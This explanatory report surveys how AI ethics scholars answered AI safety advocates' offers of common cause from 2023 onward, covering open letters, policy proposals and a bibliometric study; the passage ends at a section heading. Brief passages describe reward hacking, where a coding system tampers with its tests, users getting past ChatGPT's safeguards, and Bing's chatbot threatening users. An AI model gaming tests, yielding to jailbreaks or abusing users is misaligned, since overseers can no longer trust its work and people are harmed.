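# How AI ethics scholars have answered AI safety advocates' offers of common cause

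## The two research communities and their quarrel in 2023

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and campaigners concerned with the harm AI can do. People in AI ethics work on fairness, accountability, transparency, labour and rights, mostly in systems that companies and governments already use. People in AI safety try to prevent powerful AI systems, including ones not yet built, from causing a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The most extreme of these dangers, including human extinction, are called existential risks. Since 2023, safety advocates have proposed several times that the two groups tackle present harms and future dangers together instead of ranking one against the other. Ethics scholars have answered in very different ways, and their answers are hard to follow without knowing what each community does and how the two came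 to quarrel in public in March 2023.

### AI ethics

In this debate, present harms are things AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination, wrongful denial of benefits, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. In a typical case, UK police forces use face-matching software to search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs and identify suspects from pictures. The Home Office (2025), Britain's interior ministry, commissioned independent tests of the software. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the software at one of its lower settings returned false matches for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of Black subjects. False matches were therefore more than a hundred times as common for Black people as for white people, and Black women fared particularly badly.

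The Home Office answered that it had since tested and bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that the bias persisted, and that some investigators did not know a match was a lead to check, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. An engineer could treat all of this as a matter of thresholds and error rates, but an ethics researcher would also want to know who chose the setting and whom a wrongly arrested person can hold to account.

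Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, call this outlook sociotechnical, meaning that harm comes from the way people build and use a system, not from the model alone. They write from the ethics side and trace AI ethics to studies of deployed systems that documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, date the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s. They say AI ethics grew out of a longer tradition of research on algorithms and society, and grew faster once deployed systems began to do visible harm. Its researchers publish mainly at two conferences, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Both date from 2018, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*.

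### AI safety

A typical safety problem looks quite different. Engineers train many AI systems by scoring what they do and strengthening whatever raises the score. The score is only a stand-in for what the engineers want. For example, a system rewarded each time its code passes a set of tests can earn the reward by writing good code, but also by tampering with the tests. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking. When a weak system does this, a programmer spots the trick and fixes the score. Safety advocates worry about systems that are capable enough to find loopholes their overseers cannot see, and that have enough access to the world to do serious damage by exploiting them.

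The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the field a research agenda of five technical problems, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) recount in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The five include reward hacking and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can no longer easily check. This engineering agenda grew from an older and more philosophical argument. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity, and Bostrom concluded that making it safe had to come first. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that perpetuate old inequities.

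Safety has no peer-reviewed conference to itself. Much of the newest work comes out as preprints and blog posts, so when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared safety papers with ethics papers, they had to collect the safety sample partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The peer-reviewed work appears mostly at the big general conferences on machine learning and language processing. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics. The exact figures depend on how they defined safety (they classified work on the robustness of narrow or deployed models separately), but a rise that steep would probably appear under a different definition too. The two groups seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship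 links were between authors in the same camp.

Two ideas from moral philosophy, effective altruism and longtermism, come up constantly in the quarrel. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to choose where their money and work will do the most good. It has strongly influenced AI safety and provides much of its funding. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, define it more modestly, as the view that a person alive in the far future counts for as much as a person alive today. The stronger view follows from this premise if the future population is large enough. If a trillion people might live in the future, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation,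 and few projects for people alive today can be expected to do as much good.

People can worry about AI without accepting this arithmetic. Someone who expects uncontrollable systems within ten years, for example, is worried about people who are already alive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that oversimplified stories spread when the two fields avoid each other, including the belief that all safety researchers are committed longtermists.

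### The pause letter and the reply

The quarrel began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk both signed it, and by early May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Most of the attention went to the pause and to the letter's warning about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Further down, the letter listed fairly ordinary policies, including new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to help tell synthetic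 media from real media.

The letter opened with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and a footnote listed twelve works in support. The list was alphabetical, and the first entry was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper that is one of the best known in AI ethics. It was an odd choice, because the paper criticised large language models for their environmental costs and biases, and its title refers to its argument that such models string words together by probability without understanding them. According to Silva and Oduro, Google fired Timnit Gebru over the paper.

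Gebru and three co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They called themselves the "listed" authors because only four people appear as authors on the paper, while Bender (2022), in slides for a talk on it, credits seven with the work.

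According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations and had made some of them themselves in 2021, including systems for establishing provenance and watermarking synthetic media. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". Such inflated language, they argued, persuades people that a sentient being is behind the text, which makes them trust it too readily. It also excuses the builders, because responsibility seems to move from the company to the machine.

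The four called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of systems in use (quoted in Coldewey, 2023, *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*). PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces their list of harms: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few firms, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands. They wanted regulation that forces companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products produce.

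The reply's proposals overlapped with the letter's on more than watermarking, since the letter had also asked for liability and outside audits. The main disagreement was over the pause itself, not its six-month length. A pause changes how fast the laboratories move, but the reply denied that AI development was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". It attributed the race to decisions that companies make for profit, which regulation can shape. For the same reason, it rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever a few privileged people decide to build.

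Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said the letter put forward priorities and a story about AI that benefited the institute's supporters, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The remark is mostly fair to the letter, which mentions propaganda and job losses but not discrimination or surveillance. It is less fair to the institute, which denied being unconcerned about present harms in a page of answers to common questions quoted by Fox Business. The institute listed discrimination and bias first among those harms and thanked the scholars who had brought such harms to light. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, a proposal that safety advocates later made at length.

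Tegmark also defended the footnote, saying that to cite people is to claim that they endorse "that sentence", not the whole letter. The defence is not very convincing, because the sentence was about human-competitive intelligence, a phrase the four had singled out as hype. The institute had cited them in support of the premise they most disputed, so its appeals to common ground might understandably meet with suspicion.

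Others objected too. The newsletter AI Snake Oil, in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, agreed that misinformation, effects on labour and safety were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied. The research institute Data & Society, in *AI Harms Are Already Here*, pointed readers to the statement from its "friends at DAIR" and asked for regulation grounded in rights. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work was in the same footnote, agreed with parts of the letter but had a more unusual objection. She had co-written a paper arguing that AI as people use it today could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions about them. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

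### More than two camps

Dori-Hacohen fits neither side of the quarrel as newspapers described it, and Bristow and colleagues argue that the same is true of a great many other people. They describe two stereotypes and then debunk them. The first is that people in AI ethics care about social harms, think AI is overhyped and reject effective altruism. The second is that people in AI safety care about extinction, believe the hype and see everything as a technical problem.

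They acknowledge that the two communities have real differences. The deepest, in their view, is about probability. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond anyone's control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. The communities also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to prioritize protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize those who already carry most of the burden. But views on other questions, such as how useful AI will soon be or whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, follow this division only loosely. Security specialists and the open-source community also have concerns that belong to neither camp. The names of the camps are misleading too, because longtermism is itself a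 position in ethics, and someone the police arrest on a false match could reasonably call that a safety issue.

Some of this is hard to check, because Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals and gave no count to support their belief that only a minority reject bridge-building altogether. But other evidence supports the general point. The pause letter's signatories included Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, and Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories for *Why They're Worried* and found that some had signed to hurry regulators or get the public's attention. Among researchers with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's data, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that the separation is sharpest between the specialists at either end.

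Because these labels are loose, this report uses "ethics scholar" to mean someone whose research or advocacy is mainly about fairness, accountability, transparency, labour or rights in AI systems already in use. Ethics scholars often publish at FAccT or AIES, or work at institutes like DAIR or Data & Society, but venue alone is not enough to classify someone, since Dori-Hacohen's paper on existential risk appeared at AIES. The definition does not depend on a person's views about catastrophic risk, because otherwise anyone who accepted an offer from the safety side would no longer count as an ethics scholar.

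## What safety advocates offered

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories wanted "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. TIME pointed out that nobody so senior from the leading AI companies had signed the pause letter.

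Critics objected, as they had in March, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Safety advocates replied with "both-and" offers to work on the two problems together. They gave four reasons: both kinds of harm have the same causes, society can deal with both at once, one law could cover both, and both communities face the same opponent. Depending on the reason, an ethics scholar who accepted would be agreeing to do joint research, drop a complaint, lobby for a bill or join a political campaign.

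### The same causes

This argument slightly predates the pause letter. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in December 2022 that people who want "less racist AI now" and people who fear "murderbots in twenty years" should get on the same side. ChatGPT was two weeks old, and users had already got past its safeguards against producing racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine. Alexander thought neither group could get what it wanted while the leading AI companies did not know how to control their systems.

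Brauner and Chan made the argument more fully in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in August 2023. Both were doctoral researchers in AI safety who had volunteered to help draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. They call the choice between present harms and extinction a "false dichotomy" because they think both have the same causes. Engineers do not know how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Competition and pressure to cut costs also push companies and governments to deploy systems without enough checks, and too few people can hold them to account.

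Brauner and Chan's best example of the design problem is a health-care algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients because of racism, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan illustrate the effects of haste and weak accountability with Microsoft, which rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted its users. They also describe how the Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with AI-generated risk profiles in the name of efficiency. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

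Brauner and Chan argue that if AI came to surpass people at persuasion, planning and inventing technology, the same economic pressures would lead organisations to replace expensive workers with it, test it less and let it act more freely, until it controlled much of the economy and the armed forces. If nobody had learned by then how to make such systems do what people intend, humans could go extinct. Hinton expected AI to surpass people broadly within five to 20 years, which Brauner and Chan consider very little time to build global institutions. They compare the problem to climate change, where governments have to cope with air pollution and disasters today while trying to prevent worse weather later.

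The health-care case supports the argument quite well. The algorithm went wrong in much the same way as a coding system that tampers with its tests, because what people measured was a poor substitute for what they wanted. But the designers could have chosen a better measure of need without any breakthrough in controlling AI. The Dutch case is a weaker example of the design problem. Software produced the risk profiles, but the tax authority made the accusations and demanded the money, and better control over the software would not by itself have made officials check before accusing people. I would therefore put more weight on weak accountability as a common cause than on unsolved engineering problems, although most safety researchers work on engineering.

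The four remedies that Brauner and Chan propose are mostly institutional too:

- Governments should give the public more say over the computing power and data that go into AI, for example by monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power and for what.
- Independent auditors should examine how AI laboratories work, with a standards body to set safety requirements and national agencies to enforce them. Audits have already exposed bias in face recognition, and Brauner and Chan hope they could also catch a system evading human control.
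- People should keep meaningful oversight of critical decisions and avoid very dangerous uses such as lethal autonomous weapons.
- Companies should spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safer, more transparent and better understood in its social effects. Groups outside industry should get much more public funding.

Ethics scholars would gain a lot from this list. It makes auditing, which they helped develop, central, and it would bring public money to independent research on AI's social effects. In return, Brauner and Chan want cooperation on the common causes and want people to stop treating the two problems as rivals. They admit that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, so a scholar could accept the offer and keep a separate agenda.

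### No forced choice

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had asked for less than this in May. Answering critics on Twitter, he listed systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponization as important risks besides extinction. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He called it equally reckless to prioritise only present harms and to ignore them. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that biased software and runaway superintelligence have nothing in common. Hendrycks was asking ethics scholars only to drop the complaint about distraction, and in return he acknowledged that their subject matters.

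Hendrycks also said that the statement covered near-term risks. This overstates its scope, because extinction is the only AI risk in the sentence that people signed. Other AI risks appear only in the accompanying material. The introduction on the statement's web page refers to a "broad spectrum" of risks, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes it as "crucial" to address the damage AI is already doing.

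In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) compare work on present and catastrophic AI risks to medical research, in which scientists study many diseases at the same time. They also argue that present harms can grow into catastrophes. Mass surveillance, for example, could help make a dictatorship permanent, and disinformation could get so bad that people lose any shared sense of reality. Safety researchers have usually focused on the technical problem of controlling AI, but Hendrycks and his co-authors think researchers should also support broader social measures, because a society that ignores ongoing harm gets used to it and may "drift into danger".

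Their other argument is about timing. They cite a 1984 report on military aircraft safety, which found that developers make about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in development. If AI is similar, people who wait until a danger is obvious will find it built into the design. *Nature* had told people in an editorial headline to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with a similar argument. It asks why people should not care about both current and future risks and the connections between them, given that today's decisions about a technology can narrow later choices.

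Hendrycks's medical comparison shows that a society can work on two problems together, but not that extra attention to one takes nothing away from the other. Scientists study many diseases at once, but their funders still have to decide how much each disease gets. Whether attention to one AI problem reduces attention to another depends on how journalists, donors and lawmakers behave. The argument from timing gives a reason to start work on future dangers early, but it does not settle how much of today's effort should go to them.

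In October 2023, 24 researchers, including Bengio and Hinton, expressed the same idea in a consensus paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They wrote that misinformation and algorithmic discrimination are already evident, and that it is vital both to address such harms and to anticipate new ones. "This is not a question of either/or," they added, because present and future risks often share "mechanisms, patterns, and solutions", and investment in governance and safety would help with both. They cite two sources for this, Brauner and Chan's article and a policy page from the Center for AI Safety. This is rather thin support for a central claim, especially as Brauner co-wrote both the article and the paper.

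The paper is also less balanced in its proposals than in its diagnosis. Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which could have meant a lot of money for ethics research. But none of their five research priorities was about bias. The version that *Science* published the following May, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), added one, "inclusive AI development", meaning methods to reduce bias and reflect the values of the many populations that AI affects.

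Both versions direct the most urgent scrutiny at a few of the most powerful systems, and both warn regulators against burdening small and predictable models. Police face-matching software is far less powerful than a leading chatbot and could easily get less scrutiny under these rules, even though it can help put an innocent person in jail.

The policy page gave ethics scholars something more definite. In the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, the organisation endorsed three proposals that other people had already made. Two came from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, and one came from the European Union's draft AI Act:

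- Companies that develop general-purpose AI should be legally liable for harm, and should not be able to pass all responsibility to smaller firms with a standard disclaimer.
- Regulators should examine such systems throughout their development, including the choice of training data, instead of looking only at how customers use them.
- A person should be able to step in and override a high-risk system.

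For each of AI Now's proposals, the Center for AI Safety explained what both communities could gain. It said scrutiny of training data could reduce bias and stop companies profiting from other people's work without paying for it. Scrutiny might also help to prevent badly specified goals and slow the "dangerous pace" of research on more capable AI. The support came without conditions, since AI Now did not have to endorse the extinction statement or change its proposals, though an ethics scholar could wonder whether an ally with those reasons cared about bias for its own sake. In its newsletter, the Center said it hoped to build a broad coalition to govern AI.

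### One licensing system

*AI Licensing for a Better Future* is an open letter to eight members of Congress, dated 25 October 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, wrote it with Encode Justice, a movement of nearly 900 young people already campaigning on present harms. The two groups rejected "the false choice" between documented harms and possible catastrophes. They argued that AI governance is "not zero-sum" because good regulation now could limit bias, disinformation and job losses and also reduce the largest future risks.

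Above all, they wanted a federal licensing system similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. It would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would test for bias, discrimination and manipulation, as well as for loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have to demonstrate that an advanced system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks before releasing it.

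The two groups made three further requests. They wanted a federal agency, modelled on the one that regulates road safety, to run the system. They wanted the United States to lead international talks on standards that included China and countries that build no advanced AI but still face its risks. And they wanted lawmakers to give civil society, academics and the public more influence over AI policy, so that industry would not dominate it.

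On paper, this offer is the most valuable to an ethics scholar, because a regulator could refuse a licence to a system that discriminates. The licensing rules could also cover products like face-matching software, which the proposals from Bengio and colleagues might miss. But a scholar would have to lobby for one particular policy, and might want liability and disclosure rules but oppose licences, for instance because the biggest companies can most easily afford the paperwork. An agency with a limited budget would also have to make some of the choices that the two groups call false, such as how to divide its evaluators between discrimination and biological weapons, which the letter leaves open.

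### A common opponent

The most political offer came six days before the pause letter. In *We are fighting a shared battle*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Futerman (2023) argued that people could disagree completely about how intelligent AI was and still want the same policies. Whether AI systems were stochastic parrots or on the verge of superintelligence, a few companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, were making risky decisions on everyone's behalf with almost no oversight. Anyone who found this too dangerous, for whatever reason, had an interest in slowing research, reducing hype and increasing public and government scrutiny.

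Futerman offered ethics scholars generous terms. He told safety advocates that the scholars were right that unaccountable corporate power was the main source of danger. He also said the scholars had been better at deflating hype, while safety advocates may have sped up AI development. The safety side, he said, could contribute greater urgency and some technical methods that had already made AI systems behave better. Together they could use competition law, copyright suits, liability and controls on computing power against the companies. Futerman's field was solar geoengineering, where he said much smaller coalitions had halted development for at least a decade.

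In the comments, David Mathers objected that it matters a great deal whether AI is only a stochastic parrot. If it is, he argued, the expected harm is far smaller, and the benefits might outweigh it, just as wind farms can be worthwhile even though they harm wildlife. Futerman answered that he was writing for people who already thought the current path too risky. That is a reasonable account of who should join the coalition, but it leaves open how long they would stay. Once the companies accepted audits and liability, someone who mainly fears discrimination might be satisfied, while someone who fears extinction might still want the research to stop.

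The heads of OpenAI and DeepMind both signed the extinction statement, which made Futerman's offer harder to believe. In March, Futerman had invited ethics scholars to fight these companies, but by May a prominent safety organisation was presenting their leaders as part of a historic coalition. These companies are also not responsible for much of what ethics scholars study. The Dutch tax authority and the British police, for example, are public bodies, and a campaign against a handful of AI laboratories would do little to change how they treat people.

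Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, proposes a different common opponent, the accelerationists. This group, which includes the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, fears that excessive caution will hold back the benefits of AI. Since ethics scholars and safety advocates both want more caution, Häggström considers them natural allies. He acknowledges that the three camps have also been grouped differently. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström classes as an AI ethicist, argued together against Bengio and Max Tegmark over whether AI threatens human existence. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety advocates with accelerationists because both movements have roots in the same techno-optimistic circles. Häggström sees some evidence for Torres's view in the fact that the heads of the leading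 laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing to develop AI.

He is less conciliatory about who started the quarrel. He had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but concluded that such calls came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". He allows that the ethicists may have a point, and treats it as an empirical question whether attention to safety drains attention from ethics or makes people more interested in the effects of AI generally. He thinks it matters even more whether existential risk is real, and accepts that if it is not, there is a strong case for spending the resources on other things.

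Häggström thinks the existential risk from AI is real, and says that ethicists who dismiss it rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments. He therefore looks for psychological explanations for their dismissal, including a habit of mocking science fiction and a style of politics that struggles with a danger threatening everyone equally. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. It is also the least likely to win allies, since few people want to join forces with someone who attributes their objections to psychology.

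Häggström's advice to his own side is more useful. He still accepts the longtermist case for AI safety but has become less keen on making it in public. If AI might kill people now alive within years, talking about generations thousands of years away is unnecessary and can even make the problem seem less urgent. Safety advocates who followed this advice would drop the philosophy that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors called dangerous, without losing anything essential to their argument. Häggström ends by calling on the two communities to unite but proposes no particular policy for them to unite behind.

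The largest attempt at an alliance came in 2026 and extended far beyond the two research communities. Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, a Future of Life Institute press release, that a coalition drafted a declaration at several workshops, ratified it in New Orleans and published it on 4 March. The opponent this time was Silicon Valley. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) accuses companies in its preamble of a "race to replace" people as workers, carers, companions and decision-makers, and warns that this would concentrate power in unaccountable institutions.

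The coalition's 33 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. But most concern more familiar matters. Among other things, the coalition opposed AI monopolies and chatbots that exploit children. It wanted labels on AI-generated content, rights over personal data, legal liability for developers and, in the worst cases, criminal penalties for executives.

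The endorsers listed on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include trade unions, evangelical leaders, Encode, PauseAI and Public Citizen, as well as individuals as politically different as Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader. Another endorser is Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, whom Häggström quotes dismissing existential risk from AI as a "ghost story".

The declaration asks only for public endorsement of the "spirit" of its principles. It offers ethics scholars allies with far more political reach than either research community has, and the institute was also launching an advertising campaign on AI worth up to $8 million at the time. However, none of the 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination, although in 2023 the institute wanted regulators to test for both. The principles on liability might help some victims of discrimination, and the one on liberty might restrain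 some police surveillance, but a scholar who works on either issue would be supporting a programme that does not mention discrimination.

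## How often ethics researchers engage with AI safety in print

Most ethics scholars have not replied to these offers in their research papers, and very few of the papers discuss AI safety in any depth. The clearest evidence comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who sorted 3,555 papers from both fields by how each one treats the other field. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, and Bo and colleagues questioned researchers directly. None of the three teams set out to count replies to safety advocates, so their results are only indirect evidence of how ethics scholars have responded to the offers.

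### Four modes of engagement

About half of the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied come from FAccT and AIES, starting in 2018, and the rest are safety papers. A language model read each paper and scored it from one to four on two scales. The researchers used four-point scales because they have no middle value, which the model might otherwise choose when unsure.

The first scale, engagement, measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the two fields. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it mentions that field in passing, 3 if the field's positions are a major thread, and 4 if they are the central topic. A shared subject doesn't count as engagement, so an ethics paper about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, would score 1 if it ignored safety researchers' views on it.

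The second scale, integration, measures how far a paper brings the concerns of both fields together. A paper scores 1 if it stays within one field or treats the other purely as an opponent. It scores 2 if it acknowledges the other field's concerns but keeps them separate, and 3 if it argues that the two sets of concerns are connected. It scores 4 if it develops something that serves both fields, such as a method or a policy proposal.

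Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high and combined the scales into four modes:

- **Critical bridging** is high on both scales. The paper discusses the disagreements and looks for common ground anyway.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence** is high on integration but low on engagement. The paper covers the concerns of both fields and passes over their disagreements.
- **Radical confrontation** is high on engagement but low on integration. The paper mainly tries to discredit the other side.
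- **Disengagement** is low on both.

Each mode roughly corresponds to an answer that an ethics scholar could give to a both-and offer. Bridging is closest to accepting the offer, confrontation to refusing it, and disengagement to silence. Coexistence resembles cooperation at a distance, in which people work on shared policies or in shared institutions but keep their own agendas and reasons.

| Mode | Closest answer to an offer | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
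|---|---|---|---|
| Critical bridging | Acceptance | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Cooperation at a distance | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Radical confrontation | Refusal | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |
| Disengagement | Silence | about 96% | about 95% |

The match is weakest for cooperation at a distance. A scholar cooperates at a distance if, for example, she writes a long paper arguing that talk of extinction is nonsense but says in it that she will support safety advocates' proposals on legal liability for her own reasons. Her paper could still count as confrontation, because the model was instructed to give a low integration score to any paper that takes up the other field's concerns while dismissing its positions.

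### Few papers engage, and ethics papers confront more often

Across both fields, 95.4 per cent of the papers are disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 are classed as coexistence, 59 as bridge-building and 32 as confrontation. Only 71 of the 163 are ethics papers, and they divide almost evenly between the three modes. Any claim that ethics researchers mostly reject AI safety, or mostly welcome it, is therefore based on a few dozen papers out of more than 1,700.

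Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Among the ethics papers that discuss safety at length, 26 confront it and 21 try to bridge the gap, which is close to an even split given such small numbers. Among the safety papers that discuss ethics at length, 38 try to bridge the gap and only 6 confront ethics.

About 40 per cent of safety papers refer to ethics research at least once, while 25 per cent of ethics papers refer to safety research. Most of these references are brief, and in both fields more than four in five of the papers that mention the other field still count as disengaged.

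Coexistence is twice as common in safety papers as in ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this may be because some safety researchers have followed recent calls to pay more attention to how people and institutions use AI, but without engaging much with ethics research. They warn that coexistence can let people invoke the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. An ethics scholar who already suspected the both-and offers of this might feel vindicated, but a safety researcher who mentions discrimination in one paragraph may be sincere and simply be writing about another subject.

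Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to identify the arguments in the 163 papers. About 44 per cent of the bridging papers, and the same share of the confronting ones, discuss how to anticipate catastrophe and whether people describe it in the right terms, compared with 21 per cent of the coexistence papers. An interest in catastrophic risk therefore doesn't predict whether a paper will be bridging or confronting.

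The results on public oversight, a theme that includes independent audits and accident reporting, are more surprising. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side take it up, but only one of the 21 from the ethics side does. Among ethics papers that confront safety, seven of 26 do. These numbers are very small, but they fit the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' reply to the pause letter, which was hostile but overlapped with the letter on regulation. A safety advocate who wants help with an audit law might do better to approach ethics researchers who have criticized AI safety than those who have tried to bridge the two fields.

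The two fields may also be moving closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to compare the titles and abstracts of papers from each field and found that they grew more similar in meaning over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. They caution that researchers increasingly write with AI, which may just be making everyone's prose more alike.

### How much the silence means

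Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, often in the name of neutrality. But they count a paper as disengaged if it has two low scores, whatever the reason, and many of these papers are narrow technical or empirical studies. Someone testing whether a ranking algorithm treats groups fairly has no particular reason to bring up superintelligence, so leaving it out is not a refusal to discuss it.

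It is also hard to say what a normal figure would be, because specialists in most subjects write mainly about their own, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not compare ethics and safety with another pair of neighbouring fields. If only 4 per cent of privacy papers engaged seriously with computer security research, for example, few people would take that as evidence of a schism.

Many of the papers are too old to be replies. Silva and Oduro collected 1,602 papers published at FAccT and AIES between 2020 and 2025, of which 600 came out before 2023 and 241 during that year. Researchers probably wrote many of the 2023 papers before hearing of any offer, so roughly half of the total could not have answered one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection starts in 2018, so its share is probably higher. Even some of their examples of engagement are older than the pause letter. For confrontation they cite *The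 Fallacy of AI Functionality*, which Raji and colleagues published in 2022, and for bridging they quote Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) and Stix and Maas (2021).

The scoring deserves some caution. To check it, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored the 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, plus 100 random papers that it had labelled disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. At first it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good.

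They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and 163 papers remained in the rarer modes. Some of this improvement is probably real, because anyone who scores 272 papers will overlook things. But reading the model's reasons also made their scores much less independent of the model's. The first pair of figures is a better guide to how often two people working separately would agree, and it suggests that quite a few of the 163 papers could reasonably be classified differently.

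The model may also have missed some engaged papers. Even if all 100 of the disengaged papers in the check were labelled correctly, a sample of that size could not rule out an error rate of up to about 3 per cent. At that rate, the whole disengaged group would contain roughly 100 more engaged papers, a large number compared with 163. This would barely change the main result, since well over 90 per cent of papers would still be disengaged, but it could easily change the balance between bridging and confrontation.

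### Who writes with whom

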